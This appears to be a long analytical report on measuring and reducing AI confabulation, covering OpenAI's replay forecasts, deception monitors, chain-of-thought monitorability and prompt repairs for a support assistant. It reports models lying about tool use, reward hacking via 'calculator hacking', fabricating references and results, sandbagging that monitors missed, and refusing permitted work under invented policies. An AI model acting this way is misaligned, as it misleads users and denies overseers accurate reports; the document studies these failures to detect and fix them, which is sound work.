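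The figure for lying about tools is easier to trust. The same grader flagged 65.0 of every 100,000 turns by GPT-5.2, compared with 206.8 for GPT-5.4. Even if all the GPT-5.2 flags were mistakes, false alarms at that rate would explain less than a third of the GPT-5.4 flags.

The measuring method greatly affects the reported rate. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic and GPT-5.1 in 7.7%. Those figures pool several kinds of deception, and OpenAI obtained them with different monitors, run on traffic from a pre-release trial. In the later study, the rate of fabricated facts, GPT-5.2's most common category, rose from 0.27% for that model to 0.32% for GPT-5.4. Comparing the December figure of 1.6% for GPT-5.2 with the 0.32% for GPT-5.4 would wrongly suggest that confabulation fell by four-fifths.

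### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is the clearest example in this work of a systematic confabulation caused by training. A model that needs to do a sum uses its web browser tool as a calculator, then behaves as though it had looked something up. The sum may well be right, but the model misrepresents what it did, which can lead a user to think that an outside source supports the answer.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. In a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Williams, Raymond and Carroll traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model could earn the reward just by calling the browser, and using it for arithmetic was an easy way to do so. This is called reward hacking, where a model learns to earn a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI's summary of the replay study, *Predicting model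 behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the releases it examined.

OpenAI had no category for the behaviour when it released GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later replayed GPT-5.1 on conversations from its predecessor and found that their automated audit would have caught the behaviour before release. They know of no other new kind of misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the audit has caught the only such failure they could test it on, and that failure was fairly common. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

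An audit trail would make calculator hacking easy to count, once someone knows to look for it. The trace should contain a call to the browser tool with arithmetic as its arguments, followed by an answer that implies a search. Default logging leaves out the arguments, so the call would look like any other use of the browser.

The rate of this behaviour, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", was down to 11.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 and then tripled to 35.2 with GPT-5.4. An operator that has fixed a recurring confabulation should therefore keep running the grader for it on every later version.

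### Forecasting the rates by replay

An operator would prefer to know these rates before releasing a new version. To forecast them for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues replayed a random sample of GPT-5.2's conversations with the newer model and used the rates the graders found in its answers.

Replay has an advantage over purpose-written tests because models often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it classified about 5% of both live and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from purpose-written tests.

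The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, around the time of GPT-5.4's release, and revised them on 20 April after making the replay more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April, so the team made all its forecasts without knowing the outcome, though it made some of them after the release.

| Flagged per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
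|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lying about tools almost exactly. For fabricated facts and calculator hacking, its forecasts were far below GPT-5.2's live rates, which suggested large improvements, but both problems got worse.

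Williams and colleagues had committed to testing replay against a very simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. They penalised a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed count. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they tried every way of swapping the two forecasts within categories. Replay did at least as well as it actually had in about 66% of these arrangements, so the test gives no support to the claim that replay beats assuming no change.

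Three categories largely determine that result. Replay's penalty for missing fabricated facts almost exactly cancels its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking then puts replay behind. Replay would have come out ahead without the fabricated facts category, whose grader OpenAI trusts least. Dropping that category after seeing the outcome would be unfair, but one blind test that depends so heavily on three categories can't settle how good the method is.

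Replay looks better on large changes. Among the 11 categories whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer than an assumption of no change in eight. Across three releases, the disallowed-content categories had 13 changes of at least that size. Replay got the direction right in 12, compared with seven for OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. These figures are encouraging, but operators can't identify the categories with large changes until the live results are in. An operator who sees a forecast of a large improvement can't tell whether it will turn out like the forecast for lying about tools or the one for calculator hacking.

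Based on its first replay, OpenAI judged GPT-5.4 unlikely to bring "very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". Lying about tools then turned out to be more than three times as common as before, although it occurred in 0.2% of turns, which OpenAI might still not call very significant.

The team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to find out why forecasts failed. A perfect replay would reproduce the live rates, so any gap must come from the replay. Without these gaps, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating the replayed answers through different software from the live service, a mismatch it has since corrected. Changes in what users asked mattered less.

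The shop can copy this check by replaying a month's conversations with nothing changed before it tests a corrected prompt. Suppose the live system confabulated 100 times and the unchanged replay only 60 times. If the replay with the corrected prompt then produces 24 confabulations, the shop should compare 24 with 60, not 100, which gives a fall of 60%. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5.6, comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one. It forecast about 30% less misrepresented work completion and 10% less concealed uncertainty, and saw no calculator hacking. There was almost none in the GPT-5.4 replay either, so only a live count can confirm that it has gone. OpenAI had also changed its replay software too much to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 fairly, so the GPT-5.6 card doesn't add a second blind test.

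Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. A replayed assistant may look up an order that has since shipped, or call a service that was down on the day but now works, and a confabulation that depended on the failure will not recur. For its coding agents, OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' results. This simulator has access to the code as it stood at the time, a database of past calls and the original run, which lets it reproduce failures that occurred on the day. When the simulator had all this material, a separate model trying to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Without the material, the figure was 11.6%. If its traces contain the raw tool results, the shop could more simply return the logged result whenever the replayed assistant makes the same call.

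Researchers without access to private logs can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, only modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

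### How rare a failure can be and still turn up

The audit of GPT-5.4's live traffic found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. How reassuring this is depends on how rare a failure the audit could have found, which Williams and colleagues calculated in advance. They assumed the audit would notice any new kind of failure that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A failure with a true rate of 10 in 700,000, or 1.4 per 100,000, would occur ten times on average, but by chance it would occur fewer than ten times in almost half of such samples. The true rate has to be higher for at least ten cases to be nearly certain.

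They allowed a 5% chance of missing anything and assumed that there were at most ten new kinds of failure to find, which leaves a 0.5% chance of a miss for each. The smallest detectable rate θ is then the one at which

P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 turns, at rate θ) = 0.005

For rare events, this probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of cases, 700,000 × θ. The equation holds when that number is about 20, so θ is about 20 / 700,000, or 2.9 per 100,000 turns.

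The assumption that the audit catches anything that occurs ten times is the weak point. If the audit recognised only half of the individual cases and needed to recognise ten, the smallest detectable rate would double to about 5.7 per 100,000. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the only real example anyone has checked the audit against, was far more common than that.

Counting a failure that already has a grader is easier than discovering a new failure. OpenAI puts the limit for measuring a behaviour by replay at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

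By the same arithmetic, a small operator can detect only more common failures. If the shop had a model audit all 10,000 of a month's answers by the same rules, it could rule out only new failures that affect at least 20 of them, or 0.2%. A person who reads 300 random traces and needs three cases to recognise a pattern has a 95% chance of spotting a particular failure only if it affects about 2% of answers or more.

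## What the model's written reasoning adds to the log

Williams and colleagues gave OpenAI's graders for false statements in ChatGPT the model's full reasoning trace as well as its answer. One of their categories, fabricated facts, is defined by what the trace contains. An operator choosing a model or deciding what to log therefore needs to know how much the trace helps in finding confabulations and how far to trust it.

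### What the answer leaves out

Suppose the shop's policy tool returns an empty result for two customers' requests, and the assistant tells both that they have 60 days to return goods. In the first trace, the assistant writes that the lookup found nothing, guesses that 60 days is a common period and settles on it. In the second, it writes that the empty result means an old holiday offer from earlier in the conversation still applies. The answers and tool results are identical, so only the reasoning suggests that the first customer got a guess and the second an outdated offer. The shop might address the first problem by adding a prompt rule that the assistant must admit when a lookup fails. For the second, it would do better to make the tool return a clear error and to remove the old offer.

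A model may also write in its reasoning that it can't open a link or doesn't know a date, then answer as if it had read the page or looked up the date.

OpenAI (2024) published an example in the system card for o1, its first family of reasoning models. After a long conversation about detectors, a user asked for papers on the problem. The model supplied several, starting with an article on focusing X-rays, complete with two named authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. OpenAI's staff searched briefly for that article and could not find it. According to OpenAI, the reasoning suggested that the model could not find references and should not make them up, but it gave some anyway. The abridged excerpt leaves out this admission, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's description. The user had no such warning and would have had to look up each reference to check it.

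Reasoning can also expose a false refusal. In another case from the o1 card, a user wanted help with a study plan for what seemed to be an application to a Chinese university. In its reasoning, the model compared this to academic cheating, called it "doping" and concluded that it should not write the plan. The user saw only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". OpenAI classes this as a hallucinated policy, because no such rule existed. If the log held only answers, the model would seem to be obeying a real restriction.

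### What OpenAI's monitors found

OpenAI groups these cases under "deception". In the o1 card, the word meant knowingly giving users false information or omitting something crucial. In later cards, it means giving an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Both definitions cover much confabulation, but not errors that the model also treats as true in its reasoning.

The o1 experiment is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI prompted GPT-4o, an older model that does not write out its reasoning before answering, to look for deception in the reasoning and answers of o1-preview, an early version of o1. Of 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts, the monitor flagged 180 (0.17%). In 91 of these, o1-preview had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. Another 43 were "intentional hallucinations", where the reasoning contained evidence that the model had made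 the information up. Most of those involved requests for references that the model could not check without a search tool. The other 46 were relatively harmless.

OpenAI reported that this monitor was 92% accurate on a small labelled dataset, but readers can infer little from that about how reliable the 0.17% is. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 8% of sound answers, it would have flagged about 8,000 responses instead of 180. So its mistakes on the labelled set must have been mostly missed cases, or that set was much harder than ordinary prompts. If the monitor missed many cases, the true rate was higher than 0.17%, but readers can't tell which explanation is right from a single accuracy figure.

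OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results of running a monitor for deception on a large set of conversations representative of live ChatGPT traffic. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, the previous reasoning model, and about 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking. On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. These figures cover many types of deception, some of them minor.

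The monitor's 81% precision can't be assumed to hold for live traffic, because precision depends on how common deception is, and the internal dataset may have contained far more of it. Recall is easier to carry over. If the monitor catches 84% of deceptive responses and never flags a sound one, the true deception rate for GPT-5 was 2.5%. If it flags 1% of sound responses, the true rate was 1.3%, and if it flags 2%, about 0.1%. The improvement over o3 is much more certain than either model's rate. If the monitor had the same error rates on both models, the true rate fell by a little over three percentage points, whichever of these false-positive rates is right.

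GPT-5 did better than o3 in every category but one. It more often decided not to cite sources when its system prompt required them, but in many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and described the GPT-5.2 figure as slightly lower than GPT-5's. The pooled figures so far are:

| Model | What the monitor read | Flagged as deceptive | Monitor's stated accuracy |
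|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Responses to synthetic prompts | 0.17% | 92% correct |
| o3 | Conversations representative of live traffic | about 4.8% | Precision 81%, recall 84% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Conversations representative of live traffic | about 2.1% | Precision 81%, recall 84% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Traffic from a pre-release trial | 7.7% | None given |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Traffic from a pre-release trial | 1.6% | None given |

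One can reasonably compare o3 with GPT-5, and GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2, but not o1-preview with any of them. Comparing o1-preview with o3 would make o3 look 28 times as deceptive, but OpenAI changed the prompts, the monitor and the definition of deception between the two measurements.

Newer cards do not extend this series. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI instead reported rates for separate categories, estimated by replay. Some rates were higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, and others were lower. R&D World reported that OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" by GPT-5.6, but that statement contains no rate.

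OpenAI also measured deception rates of 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5 in a test where the browsing tool was deliberately broken. These figures are easy to confuse with the ones in the table, but they describe what the models do after a tool has failed, which doesn't happen in most conversations.

The other set concerns factual errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 card, shows at least one major factual error in 22.0% of o3's responses and 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The second figure matches o3's deception rate by coincidence. A grader with web access checked the claims in the answers, regardless of what the model had written about them in its reasoning.

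Together, the two measures suggest that a search for admissions in the reasoning would miss many major factual errors. After correcting for the monitor's recall, at most 5.7% of o3's responses were deceptive. Even if all of these contained a major factual error, they would make up only about a quarter of the responses with such errors. The same calculation gives about half for GPT-5. These ceilings are rough because the two samples may differ, and the real shares are probably much lower, since a response can misstate the model's actions without getting any outside fact wrong. In the remaining cases, the model made a factual mistake and its reasoning gave no sign that the monitor recognised. The shop's outdated returns page would cause errors of this kind.

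### Grading with and without the reasoning

Among these sources, only Williams and colleagues test how their counts change when the grader can't see the model's reasoning. They wanted to know whether outside researchers, who can't see the reasoning, could still forecast misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They graded the answers in their WildChat replays of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for the categories involving deception and similar misbehaviour, once with the reasoning visible and once without it.

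The forecasts differed from the live rates by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it. If live traffic had 100 cases per 100,000 answers, a forecast off by a factor of 2.5 would be either 250 or 40, and one off by a factor of 3.1 would be either 310 or about 32. The forecasts were closer with the reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). If access to the reasoning made no real difference, a result at least this favourable would turn up by chance in more than one test in ten.

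The reasoning may still be useful. The test covered only nine categories and three models, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also measured only totals. A grader without the reasoning could flag the wrong conversations and still get about the right total, because false alarms and missed cases offset each other. That may be enough for a forecast, but the shop needs to know which customers received a false promise.

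The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the live rates used as the standard came from graders that read the reasoning. If a grader that reads only answers disagreed with those graders and was right, the comparison would still count the disagreement as an error.

Williams and colleagues expect the value of reasoning to vary by category, and their definitions suggest how. A grader can check a misstated tool result against the tool's output, if the log contains it, but needs to see the reasoning to apply the definition of a fabricated fact. The shop could test this on its own traffic by having a grader label the same few hundred answers with and without the reasoning. Staff could then settle the disagreements using the policy and the tool results.

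### Reasons not to rely on it

A model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints about the answers to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model often did not mention the hint in its reasoning. Someone reading a log of that reasoning would not have found the cause of the answer.

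Sometimes a model's written reasoning is misleading. OpenAI found this when it tested GPT-5.2 for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In some cases that the monitor missed, the reasoning clearly stated that the model should not use a hint, yet the model was still more likely to choose a wrong answer. OpenAI's staff read these cases and judged them to be real monitoring failures. In the shop example, the reasoning might dismiss the expired holiday offer while the answer still promises 60 days. Shop staff who believed the reasoning would wrongly rule out the offer as the cause. They could catch the mistake by replaying the request with the offer removed.

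The written reasoning may also overstate what influenced an answer. In a test of whether information from memory influenced GPT-5.2's answers, the reasoning often referred to that information and appeared to use it, but the answer grader found no effect on the answer. OpenAI thinks the grader probably missed subtle effects, but it could not rule out that the model overstated how much it had used the information.

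The reasoning can also contain confabulations. The model invented the rule against study plans, which appeared in the reasoning before it affected the answer. Similarly, a shop assistant could write in its reasoning that it had checked the returns page when it had never called the tool. Staff should therefore check statements in the reasoning against the tool records, as they would for statements in the answer.

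Another objection is that written reasoning may make other detectors less effective. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) examined detectors that rely on signals such as the probabilities a model assigns to its words. Asking models to reason step by step made them confabulate less often, but it also tended to weaken these signals. An operator that switches to a reasoning model may therefore get fewer false answers but find the remaining ones harder to detect, and it would need to retest its detectors after the switch.

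### The case for reading it anyway

Written reasoning is useful if a monitor detects misbehaviour more often with it than without it, even when the reasoning is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, using 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. Some evaluations change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others test whether the monitor can identify how the model reached its result, or tell whether the result has a particular property, such as having been obtained by cheating.

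The suite's score combines two of the measures used for any detector:

score = recall × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor with a recall of 84% and a false alarm rate of 2% would score 0.82. One that flags every answer scores zero, as does one that flags none, so a monitor can't score well just by flagging almost everything or almost nothing.

OpenAI has run these evaluations on several of its models, using GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Among the evaluated models, GPT-5 scored higher than o3 on average. GPT-5.2 scored somewhat lower than GPT-5, OpenAI found GPT-5.4 slightly better than GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 was about level with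 the rest of the series.

These results answer part of the objection. Reasoning that sometimes omits the cause of an answer can still improve detection on average, so Anthropic's finding and OpenAI's are compatible. But the suite covers many kinds of behaviour in constructed tests, so an operator can't use its average score to estimate what share of invented facts a monitor would catch in live traffic. The comparison is also less relevant to a shop that keeps full traces, because its grader could check answers against the returns policy and the raw tool results, and the published comparison doesn't show how much reasoning adds to those. The evidence isn't independent either, since OpenAI's researchers designed the suite and applied it to OpenAI's models. Three of them, Micah Carroll, Marcus Williams and Ian Kivlichan, also worked on the replay study.

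OpenAI has separately tested whether models can control what they write in their reasoning. It gave them ordinary problems with an instruction about the form of the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 0.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 0.2%. These low rates make it less likely that current models deliberately shape long reasoning to mislead a monitor. They have little bearing on accidental omissions, which are probably the greater concern in a support bot.

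An operator should give much more weight to an admission in the model's reasoning than to the lack of one. If the model writes in its reasoning that a lookup failed but still gives a figure in its answer, staff have a good reason to examine that answer first, and they can usually confirm or refute the admission from the tool record. If the reasoning looks sound, they still have to check the answer against the policy.

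### When the reasoning is missing or becomes harder to read

An operator whose provider supplies only summaries of the reasoning may never see the one sentence where the model writes that it is guessing. Williams and colleagues compared full reasoning with none at all, so their results don't show how well a grader would do with summaries. Some outside evaluators get better access, such as METR, which could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning before release, according to R&D World. To see the raw reasoning, an operator would have to negotiate similar terms or run an open-weight model itself.

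The value of the reasoning can also change from one model to the next. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's.

If a new model's written reasoning is less informative, an operator's statistics can show an improvement that hasn't happened. Suppose 2% of answers misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, and a monitor with 84% recall and no false alarms flags 1.7% of answers. If a new model does this just as often, but its less informative reasoning cuts recall to 42%, the monitor flags 0.8%, and the problem appears to have halved. To rule this out, staff have to measure recall again on the new model, using confabulations found without the reasoning, for example through customer complaints or by comparing answers with the policy.

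## Correcting the prompt and the context

Once staff know what triggers a confabulation, they can often remove the trigger without changing the model. They can edit the prompt or the context, meaning the documents, tool results and earlier messages sent with it. Such a repair takes little work and takes effect from the next conversation. In Sethi and colleagues' tests of failed lookups, adding one sentence to the prompt removed most of the confabulations. Other changes that looked just as sensible have made models confabulate more, so staff have to test a repair before relying on it.

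### Rewriting the returns prompt

Suppose the traces show the shop's assistant promising 60 days in three situations: when the policy lookup returns nothing, when an expired holiday offer is still in the conversation, and when the search supplies last year's policy page. Its prompt reads:

> You are the shop's friendly assistant. Always give the customer a complete answer, and never say that you don't know. Use the notes below if they help.
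>
> NOTES: [policy text, tool results and earlier messages, in one block]

Under this prompt the model has to answer even if it has received no policy, and it has no reliable way to tell the policy from an old offer. A corrected version could read:

> You are the shop's assistant. Take return periods only from the text headed CURRENT POLICY. Before you state a return period, quote the sentence that gives it.
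>
> If the lookup failed, or no sentence answers the question, say that you can't confirm the answer and offer to pass the question to a member of staff. Do not guess why the lookup failed.
>
> Text headed CUSTOMER may be wrong or out of date.
>
> CURRENT POLICY: [version, start date, lookup status, text]
>
> CUSTOMER: [messages]

The new prompt lets the model abstain, which the old one forbade. If Kalai and colleagues are right that training already rewards guessing, an instruction never to admit ignorance makes the model guess even more. The new prompt also tells the model what to offer instead of an answer. The shop must be able to honor that offer. If no staff member will see the question, the shop has instructed the assistant to make another false promise.

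The software can check the quotation with a plain text search, which can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the policy but not that it supports the answer. For example, "Unworn goods may be returned within 30 days" doesn't settle what happens to shoes that the customer has worn twice. A sentence from last year's page would also pass the search if the software had supplied that page as the current policy.

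The shop therefore has to fix retrieval as well, by limiting the search to current policies. The software should set the lookup status by checking that the result contains a policy, instead of copying the tool's "ok". The context supplied with a request can greatly affect the output. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* compares ways of enhancing the context GPT-5 receives when it assigns codes to brain-tumour operations. One set-up produced 105 invented or misused codes, and three others produced two to eight each.

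The software should leave out of the new prompt any text that can only mislead the model, such as the expired offer. Labels are for material that the model needs but shouldn't treat as reliable, such as the customer's own account of the policy. Raw error messages belong in the trace, where staff can read them. The model needs only a plain statement that the lookup failed.

An operator may do better to bypass the model for exact values. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool for hospitals in Taiwan whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers rewrote the prompt to forbid new values and required a nurse to confirm every note. They considered the remaining risk clinically unacceptable, so the software now displays vital signs straight from the record, and the model only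 summarises narrative reports. The shop's software could likewise insert "30 days" from the policy database.

### A regression test for the repair

A regression test is a fixed set of cases that staff rerun after every change, to see whether an old failure has come back. For the returns answer, it might contain these six:

| Case | What the model receives | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Current policy | 30 days, with the right quotation |
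| Failed lookup | Empty result with an "ok" status | Says it can't confirm the period, and gives no number or invented reason |
| Leftover offer | Current policy and an expired 60-day offer | 30 days |
| Mistaken customer | Current policy and a message that mentions "your 60-day returns" | Corrects the customer to 30 days |
| Gap in the policy | Current policy and a question it doesn't cover | Says it can't confirm, and offers to ask staff |
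| Unrelated question | Delivery prices and a question about delivery | Gives the price |

Staff should take the inputs, including the raw tool results, from real traces where they can, and run each case through the same software that serves customers. In the leftover-offer case, that software should remove the offer before the model sees it. Four of the six cases require a definite answer, so an assistant that had become too cautious would fail them.

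Each case needs many runs. An assistant that still promises 60 days in 5% of attempts would pass 20 attempts in a row about 36% of the time. It takes 59 clean attempts to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Staff should also run the cases on the old system. If the old system passes, the cases don't reproduce the failure, and a pass by the new system is little evidence that the problem is fixed. The cases cover only failures that staff already know about, so the shop still needs to replay recent conversations to look for side effects.

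### Successive prompts for clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments, each on 25 consultations, and changed the prompt or the steps around it in most of the experiments.

Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and marked unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They also marked clinically relevant statements that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations, and 84 of those were major. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates,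 so this result is the lowest.

Three of the experiments show how far a change can move the counts in either direction:

| Errors in 25 notes | Earlier prompt | Revised prompt | Earlier prompt's test repeated with a fact-extraction step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

Asgari and colleagues report that the revised prompt produced 75% fewer major hallucinations than the earlier one, a drop from four to one. This is weak evidence because, even if the two prompts were equally good, five major hallucinations would split at least that unevenly in over a third of such comparisons. The result also depends on which prompt is used for comparison. Compared with the first prompt tested, the revised one led to fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor.

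The comparison also can't show which change helped. The revised prompt used a different note format, asked for all important negative findings, and told the model to leave a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript did not give it. It also dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death". Both versions let the model write "[NOT MENTIONED]", so the result doesn't show the effect of permission to abstain by itself.

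The damage from the fact-extraction step is much clearer, although the prompt in that experiment differed in other ways too. The model first broke the transcript down into a list of facts and then wrote the note. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Mistakes and gaps in the list may have carried over into the note. The team considered the results too poor to justify a clinical safety assessment.

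Prompt changes generally reduced omissions more than hallucinations. In a series of four prompts that demanded output in fixed data fields, major omissions fell from 61 to zero, while hallucinations fell from four to three. An operator who counted only false statements would have missed most of that improvement, and would also miss the harm if a stricter prompt made the assistant leave out information customers need.

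The team did all of this offline, with one model that is now old. They compared prompts on the same 25 consultations, so the wording may partly suit those and do less well on new ones. The authors all worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's own product.

### Warning the model about false input

Sometimes the user supplies the false statement, as in the test case where a customer mentions "your 60-day returns". Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in medicine in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, and gave them to six models. The invented details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*). The researchers counted an answer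 as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

The models did this in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers then added a one-line warning that some of the information might be incorrect, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Chatbots Often Spread Medical Falsehoods, Study Finds* (2025). Omar and colleagues report that the average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no significant difference.

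A follow-up preprint, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), reports more mixed results. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, which is worse than GPT-4o, but a mitigation prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%. An operator that upgraded to GPT-5 and kept an old prompt without the warning could have made the problem worse. OpenAI has released several models since, so the operator would have to measure the effect on whichever model it uses.

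The high rates don't estimate how often doctors would run into this problem. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the 300-case study as not mimicking real-world use because the study deliberately misrepresents facts. The scoring also counts only how often a model accepts the invented detail, not how often a warning might make it doubt genuine ones.

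A warning may also do less against false text that looks official. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes a study that included real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted. Models were especially likely to accept falsehoods written in authoritative clinical prose. Eyal Klang, a coauthor of both of Omar's papers, told HLTH (2026) that models tend to treat confident clinical language as true without checking it. An outdated returns page is written as confidently as the current one, so the shop should remove the old page from the search instead of relying on the model to reject it.

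### Errors that enter through the software

False material can also reach the model with nobody having written it as a claim. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examines a personal assistant that Wu built and uses. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which have language models write digests and analyses from saved notes. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that had continued for some time while every automated indicator looked healthy. Wu classes four of them as fabrications. In one of the four, a model call had failed and an ordinary script produced the misleading text, which leaves three in which a model confabulated:

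| What entered the context | What the model wrote | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages, stored as if they were findings | An analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" | Send error messages through a separate channel |
| A system alert, saved as a chat message | Unrequested instructions to change the computer's security settings | Remove alerts before assembling the conversation |
| Genuine research papers, with no label saying why they were there | An announcement of a software release that had not happened | Label each item's source and credibility |

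The "platform crisis" began with one malformed character in text the assistant had collected from the web. The character caused a request to a model to fail with an error. A logging function wrote the error to the program's normal output, which the next piece of software saved as the result. A second model call then searched the saved results for common themes and turned lines reading "HTTP Error 400" into a confident industry analysis, which the assistant sent to Wu. Redirecting the log messages stopped errors from being saved as results.

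A prompt rule against invention would have been a weak defence here, because the model could not distinguish the error messages from findings. Wu added such rules to every job that calls a model, but treats them as the last layer of protection, after cleaning and labelling the context. Some rules forbid exact phrases from past fabrications.

In one job, these measures targeted long causal chains and "therefore"-style claims that one thing must follow from another, and those patterns fell by 53% to 92%. The figures measure a change in how the model wrote, not how many false statements remained, since a model can make the same unsupported claim without the word "therefore".

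Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the 22 failures, despite 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. By design, the study leaves out anything the tests caught in time and anything nobody has noticed yet. The reader was usually Wu, who knew what the assistant ought to produce, but a customer who reads "60 days" has no reason to doubt it. The shop could partly make up for this by setting aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, as Wu does.

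Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see what the automated checks could have done. The existing checks would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, they missed the problem because nobody had thought to check for that kind of failure. With the checks added afterwards, 13 of the 15 (87%) counted as blocked from recurring, though some of these had only partial protection. A regression test can likewise stop the 60-day answer from coming back, but staff shouldn't expect it to reveal a new fabrication.

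Tests can also be broken without anyone noticing. For months, 67 of Wu's checks reported success without running any code. Wu discovered this only after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check failed to catch. Running the shop's cases on the old system guards against the same problem.

These figures describe one system with one owner, and nobody independent classified the incidents. Wu classified them with Claude, Anthropic's model, which had also helped build the system and write the incident reports, and which drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The records are public, so others can verify the counts, but whether a check would have prevented an incident is a matter of judgement.

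### Rules that leave no honest answer

After each incident, an operator may be tempted to add another rule, but rules that are harmless separately can conflict. Suppose the shop responds to the 60-day complaints with the rule "never state a return period that the lookup has not confirmed". Different managers have already added "always answer the question", "never mention technical problems" and "never send customers to another channel". The assistant can obey all four rules while the lookup works. When the lookup fails, it must answer without giving a return period, admitting the fault or sending the customer elsewhere. An invented excuse, such as a claim that the returns policy is under review, seems to satisfy every rule.

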